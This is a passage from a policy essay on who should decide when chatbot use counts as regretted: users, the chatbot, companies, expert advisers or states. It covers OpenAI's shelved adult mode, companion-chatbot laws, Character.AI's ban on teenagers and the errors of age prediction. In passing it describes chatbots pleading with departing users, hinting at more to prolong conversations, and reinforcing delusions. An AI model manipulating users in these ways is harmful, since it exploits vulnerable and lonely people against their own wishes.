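| Chatbot | What she types, and any earlier chats it can retrieve | No money, but the company trained it | She can argue with it or ignore it |
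| Company | Logs, transcripts and tests on huge numbers of users | Revenue if she carries on, less legal risk if she stops | She can complain, leave or sue |
| Advisers | Research, clinical experience and what the company shows them | Professional reputation | She has almost no way to |
| State | Expert evidence, complaints and companies' filings | Public approval, and sometimes control over speech | She can vote, campaign or go to court, if her country allows it |

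Advisers and governments usually judge whether use is harmful, not whether users regret it. A company that discounts use because experts consider it unhealthy should say so. If it says that users regret the use, it presents the experts' opinion as the users' own.

### The user

The woman can't see whether the developer trained the chatbot to end its replies with a question, and she can't compare her year with the one she would have had without the chatbot. People are also more comfortable believing that a habit is harmless. Her word is therefore good evidence of whether she regrets her use, but weaker evidence of whether it harmed her.

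Laukkonen and colleagues want users and communities to keep the power to decide what a system should aim for. Some people may want a chatbot that follows every instruction without asking whether doing so serves them, and others may want one that supports their long-term development. On this view, the woman should decide what kind of help she gets, as well as whether her use on a particular evening counts as regretted.

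The user could also decide in advance which of her answers should count. She might ask the developer to survey her on Saturday mornings, when she is rested, and to ignore what she says after midnight. That would settle the disagreement between her midnight and lunchtime judgements without anyone else choosing between them. But she would still have to make the arrangement at some moment, and she might later think she had chosen the wrong moment.

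The woman's authority is weaker when her answer changes the chatbot for other people. If a developer trains a single model on everyone's regret, each person's answers slightly change the replies everyone else gets. She can ask for fewer late nights of her own, but she has no special right to make a stranger's chatbot less engaging. Somebody else has to set the weight given to regret in a shared model, even if every user reports her own regret perfectly.

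### The chatbot

Of those who could decide whether a user's chat at one in the morning counts as regretted, only the chatbot can respond before she loses more sleep. Anthropic has given its model, Claude, some responsibility for this kind of judgement. In January 2026, the company issued a constitution describing the behaviour and character it wants Claude to have. Laukkonen and colleagues describe its approach as reasoning about ethics rather than prohibiting actions. In the constitution, Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection and also warns against paternalism.

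To apply this test, Claude has to predict whether the user would approve of her reliance if she considered it carefully, then act on that prediction. A survey records approval that people have actually given, but Claude can apply this test to a user who has never thought about the matter, and without asking her.

Predicting whether people would endorse their use on reflection has advantages. Most people seldom review their use, so a developer that waited for their considered opinions would have no evidence about most conversations. A survey the next day would also come too late to prevent lost sleep. And heavy use isn't automatically suspect under this test. Someone who relies on Claude every day to translate letters from her landlord would probably endorse that on reflection, even if she never learns the language.

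Its weakness is that "on reflection" could mean several things. The woman might reflect while tired at lunch, after a good night's sleep, or knowing exactly how other users fared over a year, and she might reach a different verdict each time. If Infante and colleagues are right to reject the inner rational agent, there may be no single verdict for Claude to predict.

A developer could check some of the predictions against real answers. Suppose a model predicts that users would endorse 90 out of 100 late conversations, and a week later they endorse only 70. The developer could then correct the model for overestimating endorsement. But the correction would rely on what people said on one particular day, and timing and shame distort such answers. Those answers are still better than no check, because a model that is never compared with users' own judgements could be wrong about them indefinitely.

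Anthropic's two instructions can also conflict. Suppose the woman says she is happy to keep talking, but Claude predicts that she would disown the habit on reflection. If Claude steers her towards bed, it puts its prediction of her judgement above what she has said. If it carries on, it may encourage reliance that she would not endorse on reflection. The least intrusive response is to remind her that earlier in the week she said she wanted to be asleep by midnight, and ask whether that has changed. She would still be answering late at night, when her judgement is in doubt, but she would have her earlier wish in mind.

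A chatbot with a long memory would have more information on which to base its predictions. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that memory systems could give a user's long-term projects and considered values priority over her impulsive requests. But the developer of such a system has to decide which requests are impulsive. A user who asks for another chapter of a story at midnight could be acting on impulse or working on the novel she has always wanted to write.

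The user can dispute what a chatbot tells her, but not the judgements that shaped it in training. Developers often use one model to score another's replies against a set of principles. When those principles conflict, Laukkonen and colleagues write, the scoring model acts as a "black-box moral arbiter", and how it resolves the conflict is unclear. A friend who wrongly thinks the woman is too attached to her phone misjudges one person, but a scoring model with the same bias could affect everyone who uses the finished chatbot.

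### The company

In August 2025, days after users lost GPT-4o, Sam Altman posted about how OpenAI might decide when someone's use was bad for them. He described the post, reproduced in Kellogg's *instead of AGI we got.. gpt-4o withdrawal* (2025), as his current thinking and not yet an official position. He wrote that the company planned to treat adult users like adults, which would sometimes include "pushing back on users to ensure they are getting what they really want."

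These two ideas can be compatible, since even Mill allowed others to reason and plead with an adult, but it depends on the form the pushing takes. If ChatGPT tells a user that it disagrees and then does as she asks, she still makes the decision. If OpenAI moves her conversation to a different model, as it began doing with some sensitive conversations the following month, it makes part of the decision for her.

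The words "what they really want" are more troublesome, because they allow the company to set aside what a user says she wants. Altman went on to say that he would be proud of ChatGPT if people got good advice, made progress towards their own goals and became more satisfied with their lives over several years, even if they relied on it heavily. He said it would be bad if they thought they felt better after talking but the relationship was "unknowingly" nudging them away from their longer-term well-being, "however they define it", or if they wanted to use ChatGPT less and felt unable to.

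In Altman's account, the user defines well-being, but the company may have to decide whether she is achieving it. If the company judges that she is unknowingly drifting away from her goals, her assurance that she is fine doesn't count against that judgment, because she couldn't report a drift she hadn't noticed. The company may be right, since people do lose track of their goals. But she can't prove it wrong unless it says what evidence would change its judgment, such as her meeting the goals she set a year ago.

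A person who wants to use ChatGPT less and can't is an easier case. She resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and the company can learn of her wish by asking her. Altman suggested something similar when he wrote that the product could talk to users about their progress on short- and long-term goals. He also said that OpenAI did not want ChatGPT to reinforce delusions in mentally fragile people. PC Gamer's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says some folk are using AI* objected that this assumes an AI system can recognise such people. The same doubt applies to recognising regret, because a conversation contains less evidence of regret than of delusion.

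The company has information that no other candidate can get, because it can compare two versions of a chatbot on large numbers of people and survey both groups months later. But it also writes the survey, chooses when to send it and sets the cut-off for regret, and any of these choices can change how much use appears to be regretted. Outsiders who suspect that the company made these choices to suit itself usually can't rerun the comparison.

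A user could contest a company's judgement more easily if she could see it. The developer might show her which evenings of use it had counted as regretted and let her correct the record, as people can correct a mistake in a credit report. This would give her a remedy short of cancelling her subscription or joining a protest. Corrections would work less well for training data, because they would come too late for a model already trained on it.

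### The advisers and ChatGPT's adult mode

A company can consult independent experts to offset its own bias. On 14 October 2025, OpenAI introduced a council of researchers and clinicians to advise it and help define healthy interactions with AI. The council's eight initial members had backgrounds that included psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. OpenAI wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that it remained responsible for its decisions.

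Hours later, Altman announced on X that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. He had not warned his own staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. He defended the plan, writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". In a post quoted by Futurism, he added that the company would still forbid things that harmed others and would treat users in mental health crises very differently.

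In January 2026, OpenAI briefed the council on what it now called adult mode, and the members reportedly opposed it unanimously. They argued that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, referring to people who had died by suicide after becoming attached to ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead. Some employees also had concerns, including compulsive use and the displacement of real relationships.

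OpenAI had first planned to release adult mode in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to work on things that were a higher priority for more users, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the project indefinitely and wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September, the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

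The council got the outcome it wanted, but probably not because OpenAI deferred to it. The company carried on for about two months after the warning. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests that the decisive objection may have come from investors, who thought the product offered little profit for the risk to OpenAI's reputation. Engineers had also found that models trained on sexual material sometimes produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out, and the company's age checks let through too many minors.

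OpenAI has followed expert advice on other matters. It asked members of the council which parental controls to build first and how to word its messages to parents. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced undesirable responses by 65 to 80 percent. In these cases, the experts helped improve something OpenAI already wanted to do, whereas on adult mode they told it not to release a product.

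The council's unanimity is also weaker evidence about regret than it may appear. No customer had used adult mode, so the members were predicting dependence from what they knew about other products and people in general. Such predictions are a reasonable basis for caution, but they can't show how many adults would have endorsed their own use of the feature. Experts on well-being may also lean towards caution because they would be blamed for approving a feature that hurt someone, and would rarely hear from adults who were denied a feature they would have enjoyed.

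Adults who wanted the feature had no way to answer the council. The public learned of the council's objection from a newspaper several weeks after the meeting. If OpenAI published its advisers' recommendations and its replies, users could at least see which arguments had counted against them. The company could also survey adults who had tried a limited version of adult mode and show the council the results before asking for its opinion.

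### The state

A government has a clear advantage over a company in that it can set rules for all competitors at once. A developer that adds break reminders or stops its chatbot from pleading with departing users may lose customers to one that doesn't. If the law requires every developer to make these changes, none of them loses business to a rival by complying.

New York's law on AI companions, which has applied since 5 November 2025, protects adults as well as children. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires the operator of an AI companion to tell the user clearly that she is not communicating with a human. The operator must do this at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Section 1701 prohibits offering a companion without a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal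 thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service.

The legislature did not try to decide which use people regret. The notice leaves the user free to carry on, so it is soft paternalism at most. It would do little for a woman who starts chatting at eleven and stops at two, because she would already know what the first notice says, and the next would be due just as she was closing the app.

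The law's future is uncertain. In December 2025, a federal executive order directed the US Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal funding from states with onerous rules. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* explains that the order does not override state law as an act of Congress could. So New York's requirements stand unless a court or Congress removes them.

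China has gone further, publishing draft rules at the end of 2025 for AI products that imitate human interaction. Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe the draft as targeting addiction and other psychological harms, and regard it as a significant step beyond the country's earlier focus on controlling content. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the draft called for a prompt to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and for emotional companions to be easy to exit and not to trap users through their design.

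Five government bodies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The draft shows what worried the regulators, but only the final version binds companies. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that providers are liable if they don't comply. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that providers must assess a service's safety and report to the provincial internet regulator before launching it, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

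A two-hour prompt like the one in the draft would reach the woman at one in the morning, which only by coincidence is when Thaler and Shefrin's planner would have had her stop. The same prompt would interrupt someone two hours into a visa application and would never reach a person who talks to a companion for 20 minutes ten times a day. A legislature has to pick one number for everybody, so its rules work best if people who don't need them can easily ignore them. Easy exits do this better than time limits because they don't depend on an assumption about how long a conversation should last.

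States have their own interests in deciding which use counts as regretted. Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) reports that the official aims of the Chinese measures include safeguarding national security as well as protecting citizens' rights. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that Chinese law also requires generative AI to align with core socialist values set by the Communist Party. An authority that polices both political speech and unhealthy attachment could cite concern about attachment to stop conversations it dislikes. Users in China can't vote that authority out, and although New Yorkers can vote for different legislators, a few thousand people with AI companions are unlikely to decide an election.

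### Revenue and liability

A company earns money when people keep using its product, so it has a reason to classify their use as endorsed. It can also lose money in court, which gives it a reason to classify use as harmful and stop it. Both incentives applied to adult mode. The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman suggested erotica would increase growth and revenue. By March 2026, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. The Next Web reports that OpenAI listed these lawsuits among the top risks to its business in a document for investors.

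These pressures don't cancel out to leave the company roughly impartial, because they depend on different things. Suppose a company earns $60 a year per user from each of two features, and a lawsuit over either would cost it $20 million. The chance of a lawsuit is one in a million per user for the first feature and one in 200,000 for the second.

| Feature | Users who regret using it | Revenue per user | Expected legal cost per user | Company's choice |
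|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teasers that prolong late chats | 60% | $60 | $20 | Keeps it |
| Romantic role-play | 10% | $60 | $100 | Removes it |

The company keeps the feature that most users regret and removes the role-play that most users endorse, without needing to consult the column on regret. Lawsuits tend to follow rare and terrible events, and almost nobody sues over lost sleep. Fear of liability may therefore do little about the common, mild regret that a company has a financial incentive to ignore, while depriving many adults of something they are glad to have. Removing the role-play could still be right if the rare harm is a death, but the reason would be the severity of the harm, not users' regret.

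Critics usually stress the revenue incentive. When OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) called the launch an admission that the company knew how to make its chatbot less harmful and knew that the harms were profitable. For example, the teenage version is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. OpenAI can therefore switch such behaviour off, so if it remains in the adult version, someone chose to leave it there. That choice wasn't necessarily cynical, though. Many adults may want a chatbot that pretends to feel affection, and a restriction that suits teenagers can be insulting to them.

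Outsiders can rarely see a company's motives, but they can look for decisions that go against its commercial interest. A developer that drops a profitable feature after a lawsuit may simply be protecting itself. Concern for users is a more likely explanation when a developer stops its chatbot from hinting that it has more to share whenever users say goodbye, even though the hint lengthens conversations and nobody has sued over it. A developer could make its good faith easier to check by announcing, before it surveys users, how much regret would lead it to change a feature.

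### Who has standing

Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ask who has the standing to define what it means for a person to flourish. Their candidates are individuals, communities, AI companies, democratic institutions, or some combination. They also ask what procedure to use for such judgements, and who should answer for them if a system fails or repeatedly disadvantages some group. They leave these questions open, but they argue that any attempt to define the good life centrally ends in paternalism or authoritarianism, because the knowledge it would need is scattered among people with different circumstances and values.

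This view is close to Rizzo and Whitman's argument about policymakers, and it has the same limit, because a developer that trains one model for hundreds of millions of people still has to choose how much weight to give regretted visits. An assembly of ordinary people could choose that weight, and it would have a better claim than the company to speak for users. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a project in which about a thousand Americans helped to draft principles for a language model, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. That model was less biased than a comparable one on several social measures and did equally well on standard tests. OpenAI has also surveyed more than a thousand people around the world about how its models should behave, and changed some of its rules in response. But the company kept the final decision, and it rejected some of the proposals, including one to allow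 erotica, because of the risk.

An assembly with binding powers could reasonably set the default weight for a shared model, or require companies to publish theirs. But it should not decide whether the woman regrets her evenings. It has no better claim to do that than her colleagues have, though a majority that found AI companions embarrassing might be tempted to say that she does. A smaller community can be just as overbearing. If a congregation or a patients' group sets the rules for its members' chatbots, a member who disagrees needs to be able to leave without losing her account and conversations.

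Laukkonen and colleagues also propose a market in which outside organisations supply values to be added to a company's model. The woman could choose a charity's settings for healthy sleep, a free-speech group's settings, or none. The company that profits from her evenings would then no longer be the one judging them. But suppliers would also want to keep their customers, and the most popular supplier might be one whose settings never told users to go to bed. The proposal would work better alongside another of theirs, under which governments license independent auditors to check whether a system follows its advertised values. An auditor could ask a supplier's users, some months later, whether they had slept better.

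## Children and teenagers

Many people who would object to locking an adult out of a chatbot at midnight would expect somebody to stop a fourteen-year-old from talking to one until two in the morning. Most accounts of autonomy support this distinction.

### The argument from immaturity

Mill limited his defence of liberty to mature adults, and Feinberg counted immature reasoning among the things that make a choice less voluntary. A fourteen-year-old may know that she will be tired tomorrow but have little sense of how a year of tired days would affect her schoolwork. A warning is enough for the man on Mill's unsafe bridge, but she may not be able to weigh one. Interfering with her choice can therefore be soft paternalism even if she has all the facts.

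A child also has parents who already decide when she goes to bed, so they don't take over a decision that was hers when they take away her phone at ten. A chatbot company doesn't acquire their authority by having a young customer. It can help parents do their job by giving them a setting that locks the chatbot at midnight. But if the company itself decides how long she may talk, it takes over part of that job and needs a further reason, for instance that parents can't see how the product holds her attention.

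In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), Feinberg argued that some of a child's rights are held in trust: she can't exercise them yet, but adults can violate them now by closing off options before she is old enough to choose. A teenager who spends a year of evenings with a companion chatbot instead of friends might lose some of those options. A developer can therefore have a reason to discount her engagement even if she never regrets it. Doing the same for an adult would be much harder to justify.

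All of these reasons weaken gradually as children get older. Psychologists generally find that by around sixteen, adolescents reason about as well as adults in calm conditions, but their self-control under strong emotion keeps improving for years. A sixteen-year-old may be able to decide at noon how late she wants to talk to a chatbot, but be worse than an adult at keeping to that decision at one in the morning. Her parents' authority also shrinks over these years. In English law, for example, a child under sixteen can consent to medical treatment if she understands it well enough.

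Legislators often choose eighteen as the cutoff because a single age is easy to apply, but a developer can relax its limits in stages so that little changes at eighteen. It could let parents set the hours for a ten-year-old, close the app at 11 p.m. for a fourteen-year-old unless her parents change the time, and offer a seventeen-year-old a lock that she sets herself.

### Teenagers who want to stop

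Some teenagers already say they want to use chatbots less. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analysed 318 posts from a Reddit forum about Character.AI. The researchers searched posts from January 2023 to April 2025 for terms such as "addict", "attach", "unhealthy" and "quit". They then used a language model to pick out posts that seemed to come from people aged 13 to 17, and removed irrelevant ones by hand.

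| What the post described | Posts | Share of 318 |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration with their own use | 60 | 18.9% |
| Attachment to the chatbots | 43 | 13.5% |
| Putting Character.AI before everything else | 40 | 12.6% |
| Shame about their use | 18 | 5.7% |
| Using it less after new social contact | 18 | 5.7% |
| Leaving because it had become too censored | 17 | 5.4% |
| Quitting and then returning | 15 | 4.7% |

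The 60 frustrated posts are close to direct evidence of regretted engagement. The posters typically thought they were using chatbots too much and wanted to stop but couldn't, much like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. A developer that made it easier for them to leave would help them do what they already wanted to do.

In the accounts of relapse, teenagers deleted the app when they were thinking clearly and reinstalled it days or weeks later, often when they felt low. Lowering the training reward for long sessions would do little to help them, because their difficulty starts before the session, when they reinstall the app.

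The posts show that some teenagers regret using Character.AI and describe what that is like, but the 18.9 percent figure can't be used to estimate how common this regret is. A search for "quit" and "unhealthy" mostly finds people who are worried, and contented users have little reason to post about their habits. The other 81 percent of posters were not necessarily content, because the researchers could record only what each post mentioned. The researchers also did not verify posters' ages, and only one of them applied the final categories.

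Some of the guilt may also come from other people's opinions. One teenager hid the habit for fear of being judged, and another asked whether a habit that brought joy was really bad. A developer that treated every expression of shame as regret would misread both teenagers.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a larger study by the same group, drew on 3,930 posts from a collection covering 260 Reddit communities. A language model classified the posts as likely to come from teenagers, but nobody verified the posters' ages. They described finding comfort, exploring their identity and rehearsing relationships, but also becoming dependent and having trouble at school. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt or grief. Notices that a chatbot isn't human, which several laws require, may therefore do little to weaken an attachment.

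### Character.AI's ban

Character.AI tightened its rules in stages before it excluded teenagers from open-ended chat. Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming a relationship with its chatbots, and his family sued the company that October. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that on the day of the lawsuit, the company introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its characters. The company later added parental controls and stricter filters.

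In later lawsuits, two Texas families alleged that Character.AI had psychologically abused children aged 11 and 17, and the US Federal Trade Commission began examining how seven companies' chatbots affect children. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports the company's announcement on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and gradually lower that limit. Teenagers would still be able to make videos and stories with the characters.

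The company said it was responding at least partly to regulators' questions. Futurism's *Scratch That* notes that the announcement cited no internal safety research, so outsiders can't tell whether the company had evidence that open-ended chat harmed most teenagers or only that it had led to lawsuits. Under Dworkin's strict definition, the ban would not be paternalistic if the company imposed it out of fear of lawsuits, though the motive would have made little difference to a sixteen-year-old who lost a favourite character.

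Teenagers had four weeks' notice, about twice as long as GPT-4o's users had in 2026. Jones reports in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that the company let some of its heaviest users ("power users") keep chatting for an hour at a time for several more weeks, to reduce the disruption. Even so, some teenagers were distressed. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing the company, called the ban a "good first step" but told Nolan that the company hadn't addressed the psychological effect of cutting off teenagers who had become dependent. She also pointed out that the features that foster dependence remained in place for adults.

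Much less is known about what happened next. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of how young people use Character.AI, describes the platform's age limits as weakly enforced and reports anecdotally that young people still get in. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that in October 2026, two days after the company filed for bankruptcy, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". Neither source shows whether the teenagers who left slept better, saw more of their friends or moved to a less careful service.

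Researchers could study the ban's effects fairly easily, because it treated people of nearly the same age differently. Someone who turned eighteen in early November 2025 could keep her characters, while someone two months younger lost them. If the younger group were sleeping better or feeling lonelier than the older group by late December, the ban would be a likely cause. The comparison would understate the effect if many of the younger group had lied about their age.

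In January 2026, Meta also paused teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide while it worked on a version for them (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*). The new characters would keep to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies.

### Laws for minors

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companies to add protections when they know that a user of a companion chatbot is a minor. They must tell her that she is talking to an AI and remind her at least every three hours to take a break. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for her or telling her to engage in sexual conduct. These rules restrict the chatbot without preventing her from continuing the conversation.

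Congress has concentrated on giving parents more control. The House of Representatives passed the KIDS Act 267 to 117 on 29 June 2026. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that the bill would require parental controls for AI chatbots and let states pass stricter laws. Platforms would also have to offer controls over features that encourage compulsive use. A Senate committee unanimously approved its own package on 5 August. *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the package would require "family accounts" through which parents could manage a child's use of chatbots. The vote sent the package's main bill to the full Senate, but the two chambers still had to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*).

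Senators have also proposed rules on children's attachment to chatbots. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the SAFE KIDS Act, introduced in June, as a response to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) covers a bill that would forbid chatbots from engaging in romantic interactions with children or encouraging them to harm themselves. The GUARD Act, proposed in October 2025, would bar minors from AI companions altogether.

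State legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, according to Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). The Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids' chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania's House passed one on companion chatbots in September, though a senior Republican thought it too invasive. Ambrose opposes blanket bans and age verification, which she considers failed ideas from social media regulation, and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

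Parental controls fit the argument from guardianship, since they leave the decision with the people who have authority over the child. They work less well if the parents are part of the problem. Some of the teenagers whose posts Namvarpour and colleagues studied had created chatbots to stand in for a missing or hostile parent, and a family account could let a hostile parent switch the substitute off. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) objects to one of the federal bills on different grounds, arguing that families should be free to handle the matter in their own ways. Parents may also not know what they are controlling. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research finding that teenagers seldom told their families about their chatbot use, and that parents often misunderstood the chatbots and overestimated the safeguards.

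All these laws also depend on what a company knows about a user's age. A company has a reason not to find out if a rule applies only when it actually knows that someone is a minor, but it has a reason to check everybody if it could be liable for failing to find out. Mullin, an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expects the KIDS Act to lead companies to check everybody. Roll Call quotes him predicting that services will turn to driving licences, passports, facial scans and systems that estimate age from a user's activity.

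### Age prediction and its errors

OpenAI already uses signals linked to a ChatGPT account to predict whether its owner is under eighteen, and moves the account to a version for teenagers if it predicts that they are. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists some of the content this version restricts, including graphic violence, viral challenges that could encourage risky behaviour, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the prediction can change, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for months may be moved to the teenage one.

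The best-known figure for the system's accuracy is an error rate of about 12 percent, which the Wall Street Journal reported in its coverage of ChatGPT's postponed adult mode. Both The Decoder and Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, say the system misclassified minors as adults, not adults as minors. The Decoder adds that this was the rate "at times", so it may not describe the current system. ChatGPT has about 100 million users under eighteen each week, so a 12 percent error rate would put about 12 million of them in the adult version.

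The reported figure doesn't cover the other error, treating adults as minors. Suppose this happens to 5 percent of adults, a number chosen only for illustration, and that 100 of every 1,000 users are minors.

| | Teenage version | Adult version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Adults | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 133 | 867 | 1,000 |

The system restricts 88 minors and 45 adults. It is right about 95 percent of adults, but about a third of the people in the teenage version are adults. That share depends heavily on how many of the product's users are minors. On a service for accountants where only 20 of every 1,000 users were minors, a system with the same error rates would restrict about 18 minors and 49 adults.

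A developer can usually miss fewer minors only by wrongly restricting more adults, and vice versa. If it moved accounts to the teenage version on weaker evidence, it might miss only 5 minors but restrict 120 adults. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each mistake is, which accuracy figures don't measure. The 12 percent also counts every missed minor equally. If the case for paternalism weakens gradually with age, missing someone a month short of eighteen matters much less than missing a thirteen-year-old, so a developer should report its errors by age.

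The two groups also differ in how easily they can correct a mistake. An adult placed in the teenage version receives an email and a prompt to verify her age. A fourteen-year-old placed in the adult version has no reason to complain, and her parents may never learn of the error. Complaints will therefore make the system look too strict even if it misses many children, and a developer that relaxed it in response would miss more of them.

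An adult can leave the teenage version by submitting a selfie through Persona, an identity-verification company. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults mistaken for teenagers thought this invaded their privacy. OpenAI calls the process fast and simple, and it may well be for someone who uses ChatGPT to write spreadsheets. It is harder for someone who has confided in the chatbot about an illness or an affair and doesn't want to connect her face with the account. If 15 of the 45 adults refused, they would stay under restrictions designed for children, and they might be the people with the most private conversations.

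Both errors would do less harm if the two versions differed less. The 12 missed minors would lose less if the adult version also let users say goodbye without the chatbot pleading or hinting at something more, and the 45 adults would lose less if the teenage version still helped with difficult subjects. Jain's complaint about Character.AI also supports making the versions more alike, since a feature that fosters dependence in a 15-year-old may do the same to a 25-year-old. A developer that removed the feature for everyone wouldn't have to guess users' ages to decide who gets it.

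### What a ban takes away

Some teenagers value the support that a ban removes. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, one described a chatbot as a free therapist and a shoulder to cry on. Another, who had dropped out of school at fifteen and seen many therapists, wrote that everything changed after they found Character.AI. Others used it to write stories or get ideas for a comic. Child Magazines' *How do teens really use AI companions?*, by researchers who study such uses, argues that the ban also silenced teenagers' creative, playful and emotionally expressive experiments.

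Feeling supported doesn't prove that a teenager is better off, and these comments come from posts that the researchers selected for signs of overreliance. But closing the chatbot doesn't give a teenager a therapist or a kinder parent. In 18 of the posts, teenagers used Character.AI less after making friends, starting a relationship or finding other things to do with people. This suggests that some of them needed company more than a limit on their chatbot use.

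Namvarpour and colleagues prefer designs that make leaving easier, such as natural stopping points, a way to save a story before closing it, and limits that teenagers help to design. They argue that a forced exit can cause shock instead of relief. They have stronger evidence for this distress than for their proposed designs, which they didn't test. In the same posts, 17 teenagers had left because stricter filters made the conversations dull or irritating, so a cruder restriction did get some people to stop, though it didn't address their reasons for using the chatbot in the first place.

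A ban is easiest to defend for young children and for chatbots that play a romantic partner, and hardest to defend for a seventeen-year-old writing a novel. Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat but keep stories partly separates these uses, though a story can also become romantic.

Everyone who was seventeen when the ban took effect is now an adult, so researchers could ask them whether they are glad the company cut them off. Harman's warning would apply to their answers, because someone may be glad of the ban because of friends she made that winter, or sorry because she was attached to a character she still misses. They would still be better able than the company, their parents or their younger selves to say what they lost because of the ban.

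## Lonely and distressed adults

The argument from immaturity doesn't apply to adults, but developers and legislators still want to protect those they consider vulnerable. They often group lonely people with people in a mental health crisis. The difference matters for paternalism because a crisis can take away a person's control over her choices, and loneliness usually doesn't.

### Loneliness and loss of control

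Suppose two men each talk to a companion chatbot until two in the morning. One is a seventy-year-old widower who lives alone, knows he is talking to software and likes telling it about his day. The other has hardly slept for four days and believes the chatbot has chosen him for a secret mission.

The second man's choice to keep talking rests on a false belief, and he may be unable to weigh the evidence against it. He resembles the man on Feinberg's unsafe bridge, except that he may not believe a warning. Soft paternalism would allow the developer to stop the chatbot from playing along with the mission and to urge him to see a doctor, even if he objects, but only until he recovers.

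English law makes a similar distinction for decisions about care and treatment. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult can make a decision unless someone shows that an impairment of the mind or brain prevents the adult from understanding, remembering or weighing the relevant information, or from communicating the decision. The test applies to a specific decision at a specific time, and an unwise decision doesn't by itself prove incapacity.

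People in a crisis can still make some choices for themselves. A woman who is thinking of suicide may be unable to judge whether her life will improve, but still be right that she needs to talk. A developer may have its chatbot withhold information about suicide methods and press her to contact a crisis service. That doesn't mean the chatbot should end the conversation, which could leave her with nobody to talk to.

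The widower has no such impairment. His loneliness gives him a strong reason to talk, but he chooses to, just as a hungry person chooses to buy bread. Still, people with few alternatives may accept bad terms. Someone who needs money urgently may knowingly take a loan at a terrible rate, and the usual remedy is to limit what the lender can charge. By the same reasoning, the widower's loneliness makes it worse for a developer to let its chatbot beg him to stay, but it doesn't entitle the developer to decide how long he talks.

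### Companionship and well-being

A developer might still want to restrict the widower's use if companionship with a chatbot made lonely people worse off, though that would be hard paternalism. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 adult Character.AI users, 237 of whom also supplied chat sessions, 4,664 in total. People who used the chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users on questions about topics such as life satisfaction, mood and loneliness. The researchers found the same pattern when they identified companionship from users' descriptions of their relationship with the chatbot or from their chats.

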